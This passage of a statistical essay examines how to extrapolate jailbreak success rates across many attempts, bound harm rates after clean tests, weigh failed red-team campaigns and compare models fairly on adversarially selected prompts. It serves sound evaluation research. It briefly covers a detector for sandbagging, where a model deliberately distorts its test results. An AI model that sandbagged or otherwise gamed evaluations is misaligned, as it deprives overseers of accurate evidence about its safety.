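where C(n, k) counts combinations, as before, and B(a, b) = Γ(a)Γ(b)/Γ(a + b). Finally, it takes the unbroken share observed at n attempts and extends it along the power law:

U(N) ≈ U(n) × (n/N)^α.

In the Beta population above, 26.4% of goals are unbroken after 100 attempts, and the formula projects 10.5% at 1,000. The exact figure is 10.6%.

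Fitting the counts avoids an error in the simpler approach, which estimates each p_i as k_i/n and puts it into 1 − (1 − p_i)^N. That approach gives a goal with no successes in 100 attempts a zero probability of being broken, however large N is. In the same population, it would project about 26% of goals unbroken at 1,000 attempts, 16 points too high.

Feng and colleagues tested SABER on 159 requests from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests, with three attacks, two target models and two judges. They made 10,000 attempts per request, applied SABER to a random 100 of them, and compared its forecast for 1,000 attempts with the result from the full data. Over the 12 combinations, the mean absolute error was 1.66 percentage points, against 12.04 for the simpler approach. SABER also predicted fairly well how many attempts it takes to break 95% of the requests. In three cases, starting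 from 200 attempts per request, it forecast 466, 382 and 197, and the true numbers were 484, 320 and 223.

The average error looks smaller partly because several success rates were already close to 100%. For one combination, SABER forecast 99.71% and the true rate was 99.97%. The error was only about a quarter of a point, but the forecast share of unbroken requests (0.29%) was about ten times the true share (0.03%). SABER also underestimated the attacker's success rate in nine of the 12 combinations, by as much as 6 points.

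The main test uses the same 159 requests at a larger budget, not new requests. If the goals were a random sample from the Beta population, the choice of goals alone would give the unbroken share at 1,000 attempts a margin of 4.8 points, even if the tester made all 1,000 attempts. Feng and colleagues also fitted fewer of the requests, and the error rose from 1.7 points with all 159 to 2.1 with 80 and 2.9 with 40. That is encouraging, but the remaining requests came from the same collection. Feng and colleagues warn that α and β are properties of the chosen requests under a particular attack, model and judge, and that a different choice may change every projection.

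Errors in α also cause larger relative errors as the projection gets longer. If 26.4% are unbroken after 100 attempts, an α between 0.35 and 0.45 gives 9.4% to 11.8% unbroken after 1,000 attempts, and 0.4% to 1.1% after one million.

### Different tails behind the same counts

The Beta curve may also have the wrong shape. It passed Feng and colleagues' goodness-of-fit checks in nine of the 12 combinations. They attribute the other three results partly to an excess of requests that almost never or almost always succeed, which gives the distribution two peaks.

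One remedy is to mix several Beta distributions. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) gives a formula for the chance of success on all k attempts under such a mixture. If "success" means a refusal, the formula gives the share of goals still unbroken after k attempts. Feng and colleagues describe another remedy, which is to add a group of goals that no attack can break. If 5% of goals are unbreakable and the rest follow the earlier Beta, the unbroken share at one million attempts is 5.6% instead of 0.67%.

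More flexible models can fit the recorded attempts better, but the attempts may not contain enough information to choose between them. Suppose a tester makes two attempts at each goal and considers two possible populations. In population A, each attempt succeeds with probability 0.1 for half the goals and 0.3 for the other half. In population B, attempts never succeed for a fifth of the goals and succeed with probability 0.25 for the rest. In both populations, the expected result is that 65% of goals have no successes, 30% have one and 5% have two. Testing more goals would not distinguish the populations if each goal still got only two attempts. But after 100 attempts per goal, about 0.001% of goals in population A would still have no successes, compared with 20% in population B.

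In general, n attempts per goal determine only the averages of p, p² and so on up to p^n. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (2026) traces this result to statistical work from the 1950s and 1960s. The share of goals still unbroken after N attempts is the average of (1 − p)^N, which expands into powers of p up to N. The data therefore determine this share for up to n attempts, but usually only limit it to a range for more.

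*What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (2026) calculates how wide that range is. It constructs populations that give identical counts, although failure declines exponentially in one and as a power law in the other. It also analyzes real results from four sets of mathematics and coding tests. With 16 attempts per problem, the highest failure rate at 1,000 attempts that fitted the data was 1.5 times the lowest in one case and more than 2,600 times the lowest in another. With 64 attempts, the highest and lowest rates could be nearly equal. SABER uses the Beta curve to pick one value from such a range. The curve did well at ten times the recorded budget, but that is little evidence that it would do well at 10,000 times the budget.

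### An exponent that drifts

Biroli (2026) disputes the power law itself in *Escaping Alignment*. In Biroli's model, −log p follows a bell curve across requests, so p has a log-normal distribution. Close to zero, the density of a log-normal falls faster than any power of p, so extremely hard requests are much rarer than under a Beta. The exponent of the decline then keeps rising with N and is eventually about (log N)/σ², where σ is the standard deviation of −log p.

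Biroli tested this with 400 harmful requests and 10,000 randomly perturbed versions of each. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the exponent rose from 0.33 at 30 attempts to 0.49 at 100, 0.74 at 1,000 and 0.89 at 3,000. No single request made up more than half of the unbroken share in this range, so the hardest request alone doesn't explain the rise. When Biroli fitted both curves to results at up to 100 perturbed versions per request and projected to 10,000, the log-normal forecast of the unbroken share was typically off by a factor of 1.2 and the Beta forecast by a factor of 1.9.

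SABER holds the exponent constant, so a rising exponent would also make it underestimate attackers, as it did in most of Feng and colleagues' tests.

The disagreement grows with the number of attempts. Biroli's fitted curve for the same model leaves about 37% of requests unbroken at 100 attempts, where its exponent is 0.5. If the exponent stayed at 0.5, one request in 270 would remain unbroken after a million attempts. If it rose as the log-normal implies, only one in about four million would. Biroli's data stop at 10,000 attempts, so they can't show which projection is closer to the truth.

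Biroli also projected to requests left out of the fit, which is closer to estimating a population. Biroli fitted the log-normal to a random half of the 400 requests and compared its forecasts with the other half. Under two strict sets of labels, the log-normal's forecasts were typically off by a factor of 1.2 or less, and the Beta's by factors of 1.3 to 1.6. Under a lenient judge, the log-normal's error for a smaller model grew to a factor of almost 3, because one or two requests determined the tail of each half.

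### Why the decline turns exponential

Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, report that the decline follows a power law in some experiments and gains an exponential part in others, typically when the attack is strong relative to the model's safety training. They prove that, under an assumption about the hardest prompts, the unbroken share approaches

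constant × N^(−ν) × e^(−μN).

If success probabilities extend to zero, μ is 0 and only the power law remains. If their minimum is a positive value p_0, then μ = −log(1 − p_0) and the exponential part eventually dominates. Halder and colleagues interpret a positive μ as a sign that even the safest prompts have some chance of an unsafe response under attack.

But any finite set of breakable prompts has a smallest success probability, so its curve must become exponential even if the population's never does. Biroli argues that the reported crossover is consistent with this finite-set effect. To check, Biroli drew random subsets of the 400 requests. Each subset followed the population curve until its hardest request dominated, which happened later in larger subsets. If the crossover came from a minimum probability shared by all requests, its position should stop changing as the subsets grow.

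This is good evidence that a finite set can produce such a crossover, but it doesn't show that the set caused every crossover in Halder and colleagues' data, which came from other attacks.

The judge's errors can also create an exponential tail. If its only errors are independent false positives at rate f, the share of goals judged unbroken after N attempts is (1 − f)^N × U(N). With f = 0.1%, the Beta population appears to have 3.9% of goals unbroken at 1,000 attempts instead of 10.6%. Biroli found a real case of this. Under the lenient judge, the hardest of the 400 requests succeeded about once in 111 attempts, which put the crossover near 100. Biroli then labelled 97 responses that only this judge had flagged, all to the 20 hardest requests, and found that two were harmful. A tester who sees exponential decline should therefore read some of the successes on the hardest goals before drawing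 conclusions about the model.

### Which projections survive

For the tested goals, the safest projection is a lower bound. The success rate at a larger budget will be at least the rate at 100 attempts, apart from sampling error. This bound doesn't require fitting a curve, because a goal that broke within 100 attempts stays broken. Forecasting the rate itself requires a model of the goals that haven't broken yet, since their records look the same whether the chance of success per attempt is one in a thousand or zero. The tester can check the model by making many more attempts at those goals alone. Kazdan and colleagues do something similar by always sending the next attempt to a problem with the fewest successes so far. This rule doesn't bias the likelihood, because it uses only recorded results, and their Beta-binomial fit allows unequal numbers of attempts. They caution that even with unlimited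 attempts, the fitted Beta may not give the true rate for a finite list of problems.

To project a success rate for a population, the tester also needs a random sample of goals and a model of goals harder than any in the sample. More attempts at the same 159 goals would reveal the hardest of them, but the difficulty of the hardest goal varies widely between samples from the Beta population. An attempt at that goal typically has about a one in four million chance of success, but in one sample in ten the chance would be greater than one in 200,000.

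All these curves assume that attempts are independent, which isn't true when an attacker learns from earlier attempts. Suppose each of the first 500 attempts at a goal has a 0.1% chance of success. If that chance never changes, the probability that all of the first 1,000 attempts fail is 37%. If the attacker uses the first 500 refusals to find an approach that works 1% of the time, and uses it for the next 500 attempts, the probability is 0.4%. The first 500 results have the same distribution in both cases, so a curve fitted to them can't distinguish the two attackers. Kazdan and colleagues exclude adaptive attacks from their method for this reason, and Biroli excludes attacks that revise their prompts step by step.

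The one-sided bound still applies to an attacker who learns from earlier attempts, as long as a larger budget doesn't change how the attacker uses the first attempts. To measure how much the success rate rises, the tester has to run the whole attack procedure at the larger budget on at least a random sample of the goals.

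## What does it show when no harmful response is found?

A model may still respond harmfully some of the time even if a test finds no harmful response, so the tester can report only an upper limit on the harm rate. Suppose a tester sends 520 prompts ten times each, and the judge labels all 5,200 responses harmless. The 95% upper limit is about 0.058% for the fixed-set rate F and about 0.57% for the population rate μ.

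### Two limits from one clean test

The upper limit is the harm rate at which all 5,200 responses would still be harmless 5% of the time. If every response had the same probability F of being harmful, the chance that all were harmless would be (1 − F)^5200, which equals 5% when F = 1 − 0.05^(1/5200), or 0.058%.

Real prompts have different probabilities. With n prompts and K responses to each, the chance of a clean test is the product of (1 − p_i)^K over the prompts, and its logarithm is K × Σ log(1 − p_i). The function log(1 − p) is concave, meaning that its graph curves downwards. The average of a concave function over several points is never more than its value at their average, so

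(1/n) × Σ log(1 − p_i) ≤ log(1 − F),

and the chance of a clean test is at most (1 − F)^(nK). For a given F, differences between prompts can only make a clean test less likely, so the limit of 0.058% holds whatever the p_i are.

For the population rate μ, a randomly drawn prompt gives K harmless responses with probability E[(1 − p)^K]. This is at most 1 − μ, because (1 − p)^K is never more than 1 − p, so the chance of finding no harmful response across n prompts is at most (1 − μ)^n. With n = 520, the 95% upper limit on μ is 1 − 0.05^(1/520), or 0.57%, whatever the value of K. A lower limit wouldn't be safe, because the harm may come from a few untested prompts that always produce a harmful response.

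The tester could lower the limit for μ to 0.088% by also assuming that no prompt in the population works more than one time in ten. But small changes in wording can greatly change how often a prompt works. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, had a language model write 25 ordinary rewrites of each of 309 harmful requests. For one request to Llama 3.1 8B, the estimated probability of a harmful response rose from about one in eight million for the original to 28% for the worst rewrite.

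Both limits are close to 3 divided by the number of trials, a shortcut called the rule of three. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) credits Hanley and Lippman-Hand with the classic 1983 warning that zero observed events don't imply zero risk.

The fixed-set limit holds only if the responses are independent given the prompts and the tester didn't edit the prompt list after seeing the responses. A tester who removes every prompt that produced harm can always report no harmful responses. The limit for μ also requires the prompts to be drawn independently from the stated population. If the 520 prompts were 52 requests in ten wordings each, and wording made no difference, the limit for μ would be 5.6%. Both limits apply to harm as labeled by the judge. If the judge missed a fifth of harmful responses, whichever prompt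 they came from, the limits on actual harm would be a quarter higher.

The choice of unit can change the upper limit even when the data stay the same. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), which proposes a protocol for AI evaluation, found no false alarms among 20 components of a system, which puts the upper limit on the false-alarm rate at 13.9%. Counting each component separately under each operating condition gave zero out of 54 and a limit of 5.4%. The paper bases its formal claim on the 20 components and treats the finer count as descriptive. This seems right, since the same component is unlikely to give independent results under two conditions.

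### The evidential ceiling

An upper limit doesn't tell a developer how far a clean test should change their opinion of a model. To measure this, Kaur compares two hypotheses: the harm rate is at an elevated level p_u, or it is at an acceptable level p_s, which in most of the examples is half as high. The likelihood ratio of a clean test on n independent prompts is

Λ = [(1 − p_u) / (1 − p_s)]^n.

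The odds of elevated risk after the test are the odds before it multiplied by Λ. With 520 prompts and rates of 1% and 0.5%, Λ is 0.073, so the odds fall by a factor of about 14. With rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, Λ is 0.77, so someone who thought the two hypotheses equally likely before the test would still give elevated risk a 44% probability after it.

Kaur defines the evidential ceiling as the largest factor by which one result can change the odds within a fixed testing budget. The rarer the harm is, the more prompts must be tested without a harmful response to reach a given standard.

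| Elevated rate | Prompts needed for under a 5% chance of a clean test at that rate | Prompts needed to halve the odds | Prompts needed to divide the odds by 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 299 | 138 | 458 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 1,386 | 4,602 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 13,862 | 46,049 |
| 0.001% | 299,572 | 138,629 | 460,514 |

Testing 100,000 prompts is enough to halve the odds only if the elevated rate is at least 0.0014%, or about one in 72,000. Kaur concludes that for rarer harms, developers should stop asking for larger benchmarks and rely on other kinds of evidence. This threshold assumes that the acceptable rate is half the elevated rate. If the acceptable rate were zero, the threshold would fall to 0.0007%, but 100,000 prompts would still be too few for a harm that occurs once in ten million messages.

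The amount of evidence needed depends on how bad a mistake would be. In one of Kaur's examples, a regulator judges that releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, and starts from even odds that the model is unsafe. A test that finds no harmful responses must then divide those odds by 100, which takes 915 prompts at a harm rate of 1% and 92,097 at 0.01%.

Even very large tests have such a boundary. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) warns that simulating a deployment from past conversations can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million. The accompanying paper, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, allows for this in its preregistered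 hypothesis, which was only that no new kind of misaligned behaviour would occur at or above a rate of about 0.003%.

### When an adaptive search fails

Red teams often report that experts attacked a model for weeks and found nothing. The whole campaign again counts as one trial, however many prompts it contained, and Kaur asks how often such a campaign would succeed. Let q₁ be its chance of success against an unsafe model and q₀ its chance against a safe one. A failed campaign then multiplies the odds that the model is unsafe by

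(1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀).

Evidence is often measured in bits, where one bit halves the odds.

| q₁ (unsafe model) | q₀ (safe model) | Effect of one failed campaign on the odds | Bits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 10% | divides them by 9 | 3.17 |
| 90% | 85% | divides them by 1.5 | 0.58 |
| 90% | 90% | none | 0 |
| 10% | 0.1% | divides them by 1.1 | 0.15 |

The first three rows use Kaur's rates. If the elevated rate were 0.1%, a passive benchmark would need roughly 4,400 clean prompts to match the 3.17 bits. I added the last row to show that a large ratio between the success rates isn't enough to make a failure informative. That procedure succeeds a hundred times as often on unsafe models as on safe ones, but it usually fails on both, so a failure gives little evidence about whether a model is safe.

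More attempts raise both rates. Suppose each attempt independently succeeds with probability 1% on an unsafe model and 0.1% on a safe one. After 250 attempts, q₁ is 92% and q₀ is 22%, and a failed search divides the odds that the model is unsafe by almost 10. After 1,000 attempts, a failed search divides them by about 8,500, but 63% of safe models will have produced a harmful response. A tester who treats any success as proof that a model is unsafe would reject most of the safe ones.

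To estimate q₁, the tester runs the whole procedure on several positive controls, which are models known to be unsafe in the relevant way, and counts how often it succeeds. To estimate q₀, the tester does the same with models that other evidence shows to be acceptable. This is harder because few models come with such evidence, but even an upper bound on q₀ is useful, since it gives a lower bound on the evidence from a failed search.

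*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) estimates both rates for an automated check on sandbagging, which is when a model deliberately distorts its test results. At the chosen threshold, the check flagged 10% of 171 genuine models. Among runs with plain instructions to sandbag, it flagged 10 of 11 with targeted sandbagging but only 2 of 11 with uniform sandbagging. Passing the check therefore divides a model's odds of targeted sandbagging by about 10, but its odds of uniform sandbagging by only 1.1. A positive control shows how well a procedure detects one kind of unsafe model, and a model with a different problem may still pass easily.

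Small controls also leave q₁ uncertain. Ten detections in 11 runs are compatible with a true rate as low as 59%. At that rate, passing the check would only about halve the odds of targeted sandbagging. Kaur adds that if the target model recognises the test and behaves differently, a q₁ measured on the reference model will be too high. I am just as concerned that planted weaknesses may be easier to find than natural ones.

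Without estimates of q₁ and q₀, we can't tell how much a failed search should change the odds. The tester can still put an upper limit on the procedure's success rate, but the limit is very weak when there are few campaigns. At 95% confidence, the upper limit is 95% after one failed campaign and 26% after ten independent failures. If the tester ran the procedure separately on 100 randomly drawn goals and it failed on all of them, the upper limit for θ, the procedure rate, would be 3%.

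### When one failure is enough

One verified harmful response proves an existence claim, such as "This model can produce instructions for making a nerve agent," no matter how the tester found the prompt. But it usually can't settle a claim about rates, such as "This model produces such instructions in fewer than one conversation in a million."

One harmful response proves that the model is capable of the harm, but it can also favour the lower of two hypothesised rates. If a tester sends each of 520 randomly sampled prompts once and gets one harmful response, the 95% interval for μ runs from 0.005% to 1.07%. The tester would expect about five harmful responses if μ were 1%, and between two and three if it were 0.5%. By Kaur's formula, finding just one multiplies the odds of 0.5% against 1% by about seven.

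When a model samples its responses, a test that finds no harmful response can't prove that none is possible, because the probability of harm may be tiny without being zero. Angell and colleagues sent 313 harmful requests to Llama 3.1 8B without any jailbreak. When the model gave one response to each request, always choosing the most likely next token, 1.6% of the requests got a harmful response. When it gave 10,000 responses to each at a temperature of 1, 74% got at least one. For many requests, it is therefore more useful to ask how often harm occurs than whether it can.

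For a single prompt, a search can help answer that question if the tester can see the probabilities from which the model draws each piece of text. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) search for harmful responses and calculate the exact probability of each by multiplying the probabilities of its pieces. If the search finds three different responses with probabilities of 1, 0.4 and 0.1 in a million, then p_i is at least 1.5 in a million. A biased search doesn't invalidate this bound, because missing some harmful responses can only make the total too low. The bound is certain, rather than a 95% limit, if the judge is right and no response is a continuation of another. However, the method gives no upper limit on p_i.

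Angell and colleagues estimate p_i itself by importance sampling. They draw responses from an altered version of the model that is more prone to harm, then weight each response by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. This is inverse-probability weighting again, applied to responses instead of prompts. They report estimating probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples, whereas usually none of 500 ordinary responses would be harmful. The method requires access to the model's weights.

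Searching for harmful prompts usually makes it impossible to estimate how often harmful responses occur, because the search stops sampling from the original distribution of prompts. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, estimate the rate by searching in stages. They draw prompts from a stated distribution, keep the fraction with the most severe responses, and generate new prompts from the part of the distribution that meets the severity cutoff for that fraction. If each of three stages keeps the worst 10%, and 40% of the final prompts reach the target severity, the estimated probability for the original distribution is 0.1³ × 0.4, or 0.04%.

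This works only if the judge gives the search graded scores that distinguish a near miss from a plainly safe response. Eshra and colleagues applied it to overlong and repetitive responses, using strings of text fragments generated from random numbers. They describe the results as controlled reference measures, not estimates of how often the behaviour occurs in deployment.

### Forecasting from near misses

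A clean test may contain prompts that came close to producing harm. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use them to predict the worst prompts in a much larger set. They first estimate the per-prompt probability p for each test prompt and convert it to a score,

ψ = −log(−log p).

Let S(ψ) be the share of prompts with scores above ψ. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, suggests that for many distributions log S(ψ) is close to a straight line at the highest scores. Jones and colleagues fit that line to the ten highest scores and extend it. Along this line, −log p falls by the same factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold.

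Suppose that in a test of 1,000 prompts, one prompt in 100 has a probability of at least one in a million, and one in 1,000 has a probability of at least one in 10,000. The exponent shrinks from 6 to 4, a factor of two thirds, so the line continues as follows.

| Share of prompts | Their probability is at least | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 100 | 0.0001% | test |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.01% | test |
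| 1 in 10,000 | 0.2% | forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1.7% | forecast |

In the main experiments, a language model wrote 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. Jones and colleagues used 100 to 1,000 of the prompts to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so some misses must have been very large. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. It also underestimated the risk in 72% of cases, compared with 34% for the line.

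Most of these tests measured the probability of one sentence or keyword, which is quick to compute but misses other ways of giving the same information. A smaller test sampled responses repeatedly and counted those that contained the keyword anywhere. The average error in that test was only 0.17 orders of magnitude. The forecasts correctly predicted whether any prompt's probability would exceed one half in 75% of cases.

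The method assumes that test prompts and deployment prompts come from the same distribution, and Jones and colleagues acknowledge that attackers may adapt their prompts to the model. Even if the distribution is the same, the test may be too small to include a rare but dangerous kind of prompt. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives an example in which one prompt in a hundred million is likely to make a model comply. A test of a million prompts would probably contain none of these, but a deployment with ten billion would contain about a hundred. Extrapolating from the scores of ordinary prompts will not predict the rare ones if those scores carry no information about them.

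Schwarzer and Niekum tested the forecasts on real user prompts marked as toxic, scoring each prompt by the probability that the response begins with an offensive word. The forecasts were too low for all eleven models. In one case, chosen to illustrate a large error, they split 2,300 prompts at random into a test set of 250 and a deployment set of 2,050, and the forecast was too low by a factor of about 60. Because the split was random, a shift in the prompts can't explain the error. Schwarzer and Niekum attribute such errors to chance variation in the highest scores, a tail that isn't straight, and rare kinds of prompt that the test set lacks. A low forecast is therefore weak grounds for reassurance, though a high one is still a useful warning.

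### How long until the first unsafe response?

Davidov, Feldman and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs*, predict how many responses to a prompt it takes to get an unsafe one. They call this number T and calculate a bound L for each new prompt, so that T is at least L for, say, 90% of new prompts. If a prompt's responses are independent and each has a known probability p of 0.1% of being unsafe, the ideal bound is 106, because the chance that the first 105 responses are all safe is about 90%.

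In practice p is unknown, and many prompts produce nothing unsafe within the budget. Medical researchers face the same problem with patients who are still alive when a study ends. Davidov and colleagues apply the medical researchers' methods in four steps.

1. Train a program to predict, for each prompt, the number of responses by which the first unsafe one will have arrived with a given probability.
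2. Take a separate calibration set of prompts, and decide how many responses to generate for each before seeing any. To save money, some prompts selected at random get none, with known chances.
3. Estimate how often the first unsafe response arrives earlier than predicted, weighting each prompt by the inverse of its chance of selection.
4. Choose the least cautious predictions for which the estimated error stays within 10%.

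The guarantee holds even if the prediction program is poor, although the bounds may then be too low to be useful. It allows for error from the finite calibration set, with a stated chance of failing because that set happened to be unrepresentative. The responses to a prompt needn't be independent, so an attacker could revise each attempt, as long as the calibration data came from the same process. But the prompts must be independent draws from one distribution, and the tester can't extend a prompt's budget after seeing suspicious early responses.

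Davidov and colleagues tested the method on 99,442 sentence openings, which Llama 3.2 1B completed and an automated classifier checked for toxic text. Coverage stayed close to 90% at every budget, and larger budgets gave higher, more informative bounds. But the 90% is an average over all prompts. If a developer exempts the prompts with the highest bounds from further checks, coverage for that group could be well below 90%.

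## Can models be compared on prompts found against one of them?

Prompts found by attacking one model can show how two models behave on those prompts, but not which is safer in general, because the attackers searched for only one model's weaknesses. In the 1,000-candidate example, two equally safe models can have harm rates of 42.5% and 5.9% on the prompts that worked against one of them. A fair comparison needs prompts that testers chose without seeing either model's responses, or an equal search against both.

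### Two models on the same prompts

Suppose a tester picks n prompts before seeing any responses and sends each one K times to each of two models, A and B. Let a_i and b_i be the models' probabilities of a harmful response to prompt i, and let d_i = a_i − b_i. Averaging d_i over the tested prompts gives the difference between the fixed-set rates, and averaging it over the population gives the difference between the population rates. The difference between the observed shares of harmful responses, S_A − S_B, estimates both.

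Once the prompts are fixed, the models' responses are independent of each other, so their variances add. Let W_A and W_B be the averages of a(1 − a) and b(1 − b), and V_A and V_B the variances of a and b. The variance of S_A − S_B is then

- fixed set: (W_A + W_B) / (nK)
- population: [V_A + V_B − 2Cov(a, b) + (W_A + W_B)/K] / n.

The covariance is positive if the prompts that get past one model tend to get past the other. If each model had its own random sample of prompts, this term would be zero and the population variance would be larger. Miller calls the reduction from using the same prompts "free" because it takes no extra data, and expects it even between unrelated models.

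In the earlier 200-prompt example, with K = 10, suppose both models have the same mix of probabilities and the correlation between a and b is 0.8. The margin for the difference between the population rates is 2.0 points with shared prompts and 3.6 points with separate samples. The margin for the difference between the fixed-set rates is 1.3 points.

On the fixed set, pairing keeps differences between prompt lists out of F_A − F_B. There is no covariance to subtract, because the prompts don't vary. Pairing also gives a better margin when K = 1 and the tester can't estimate W. The variance of the paired differences between labels is then about W_A + W_B + Var(d), which is too large for the fixed set by Var(d), while the unpaired formula is too large by V_A + V_B. In the example, the correct margin with one response per prompt is 4.0 points, the paired formula gives 4.3, and the unpaired formula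 gives 5.3.

Wang shows that on HumanEval, a set of 164 coding problems, the gap between two models that each solve about half the problems must be about 11 points to be significant in an unpaired test and 8 points in a paired test. Pairing and also averaging over repeated answers lowers the required gap to between 2 and 4 points.

Pairing can't correct for a judge that makes different errors on different models. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a case in which two judges often mistook one of Claude 2.1's safe behaviours for harm, a mistake they rarely made with other models.

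### Selecting the prompts on one model

Now suppose the tester sends the 1,000 candidates to model A once each, keeps the 59 or so that produce a harmful response, and compares A with B on fresh responses to those prompts. As before, A has 100 strong prompts (probability 0.5) and 900 weak ones (0.01). B also has 100 strong prompts and 900 weak ones, but which prompts are strong for B is unrelated to which are strong for A. Both models have a harm rate of 5.9% over the candidates.

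A's rate on the kept prompts is again 42.5%. But A's responses carry no information about which prompts are strong for B, so for B the kept prompts are a random sample of the candidates, and its expected rate is 5.9%.

Fresh responses remove A's luck but not this 36.6-point gap, which is a real difference between the two models' fixed-set rates on these prompts. With 20 fresh responses per prompt from each model, the margin of error is about 2.8 points, and more responses would only narrow the interval around the same gap.

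Selection can even reverse the order of the models. If B had 200 strong prompts instead of 100, its rate over the candidates would be 10.8%, nearly twice A's. But on the prompts kept from A's run, A's rate would be 42.5% and B's would be 10.8%.

The general formula follows from the selection rule. The tester keeps prompt i with probability a_i, so B's rate on the kept prompts is approximately Σa_i b_i / Σa_i, which equals F_B + Cov(a, b)/F_A. Here F_A and F_B are the rates over all the candidates. A's own rate on the kept prompts is F_A + V_A/F_A, as before, so

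gap ≈ (F_A − F_B) + (V_A − Cov(a, b)) / F_A.

The first term is the true difference over the candidates, and the second comes from selection. If the models have equal rates and variances, the gap is (1 − r) × 36.6 points, where r is the correlation between a and b.

| Correlation between the models | A on the kept prompts | B on the kept prompts | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 42.5% | 5.9% | 36.6 points |
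| 0.5 | 42.5% | 24.2% | 18.3 points |
| 0.9 | 42.5% | 38.9% | 3.7 points |
| 1 | 42.5% | 42.5% | none |

Two versions of one model probably belong near the bottom of this table, and models from different developers further up. A tester could estimate r by sending a random sample of candidates to both models several times, but could then compare the models fairly on that sample alone.

Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish direct attacks, developed on the target model, from transfer attacks, developed on another model. The kept prompts are a direct attack on A and a transfer attack on B. Each rate is correct for its kind of attack, but the difference between them doesn't measure the models' relative safety.

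The same problem has appeared in ordinary language tests. In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) used 18 models in turn to filter four test sets. For each model, they trained many simple classifiers on its internal representations of the examples and removed the examples that the classifiers usually got right. On MNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering. After filtering with the strongest model, no model scored above 45%.

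The filtered sets were harder for nearly every model, but their ranking depended on which model was used for filtering. Models did much worse when they shared a pretrained base with the filtering model. Filtering also tended to keep examples whose labels human annotators disagreed about. A red team that keeps only successful prompts may likewise end up with many borderline cases, so that comparisons between models depend on responses that people would judge differently.

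### Designs that treat the models alike

*Jailbreak Distillation* (2025) defines a safety benchmark as a set of goals, each paired with an attack prompt that rewrites the goal to get past a model's safeguards. A tester who reuses the whole pair also reuses whatever search produced the attack prompt. The tester has three ways to avoid favouring the model that the search didn't target.

The simplest way to compare the models fairly is to use an independent set of prompts. In the example, the tester has already sent 1,000 candidates to A. If they also send all of them to B and count every result, including the failures, the comparison is fair over those candidates, with a margin of 1.6 points.

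Another option is to keep the goals and run the same search separately against each model, with the same budget and the same way of counting attempts. The tester then compares how many goals each search achieves. Comparing harm rates on the prompts each search kept would be a mistake. Suppose ten candidate prompts each have a 0.5 probability of producing harm from a third model, and the rest never do. About five would survive the screening, with a true harm rate of 50%. That is higher than A's 42.5%, although the third model's rate over all the candidates is only 0.5%.

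The tester can also freeze a prompt-writing program and send the new prompts it writes to both models. The comparison then covers only prompts from that program, and if its developers tuned it against A, the new prompts will still tend to target A's weaknesses. Tuning the program against neither model, or by the same amount against both, is safer.

Merging the prompts found against A with those found against B can give the wrong answer about which model has the higher harm rate. If the tester counts prompts found against both models twice, prompt i has an expected weight of a_i + b_i in the merged set. Multiplying this weight by the difference in harm probability, a_i − b_i, gives a_i² − b_i², so the comparison depends on the squares of the probabilities. Suppose there are 1,000 candidate prompts. A produces harm half the time on 100 of them and never on the rest, while B produces harm a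 fifth of the time on 300 and never on the rest. B's rate over the candidates is 6% and A's is 5%, but on the merged set A's rate is about 12 points higher.

### Testing a fix

A developer who trains a model on the found prompts and tests it again is also comparing two models, with prompts that were selected by testing the older one. Suppose the 1,000 candidates were a random sample from a million prompts with the same mix, and training removes all harmful responses to the 59 kept prompts but changes nothing else.

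| Prompts | Harm rate before | Harm rate after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 59 kept prompts | 42.5% | 0% |
| 1,000 candidates | 5.9% | 3.4% |
| Population of a million | 5.9% | 5.9% |

Real training usually affects similar prompts too, but re-testing on the same 59 can't show how many. One remedy is to set aside a random half of the found prompts before training. If the model improves only on the half it trained on, training has had little effect beyond those prompts.

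An improvement on the half set aside is better evidence, but it can still exaggerate the benefit. Suppose that retraining only moves the model's weaknesses, so that the new version has as many strong prompts as the old one but in unrelated places, as in the zero-correlation case. The rate on the half set aside would fall from 42.5% to 5.9%, an apparent reduction of 86%, while the population rate stayed the same. The developer therefore also needs a new random sample from the population, or a new search with the same budget against each version.

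### Reusing a test set

A developer can adapt to a test without training on its prompts, by trying many versions of a model and keeping the ones that score well. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, simulated an extreme case. They generated 20,000 records, each with 10,000 random measurements and a label decided by a coin toss, so no rule could predict the labels with more than 50% accuracy. They used half of the records as a training set and kept the other half as a holdout set for checking results.

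The simulated analyst selected measurements that correlated with the label in the same direction in both halves, and combined 500 of them into a prediction rule. The rule was more than 63% accurate on the holdout set, although its true accuracy was 50%. The holdout set was no longer an independent check because the analyst had used it to choose the measurements.

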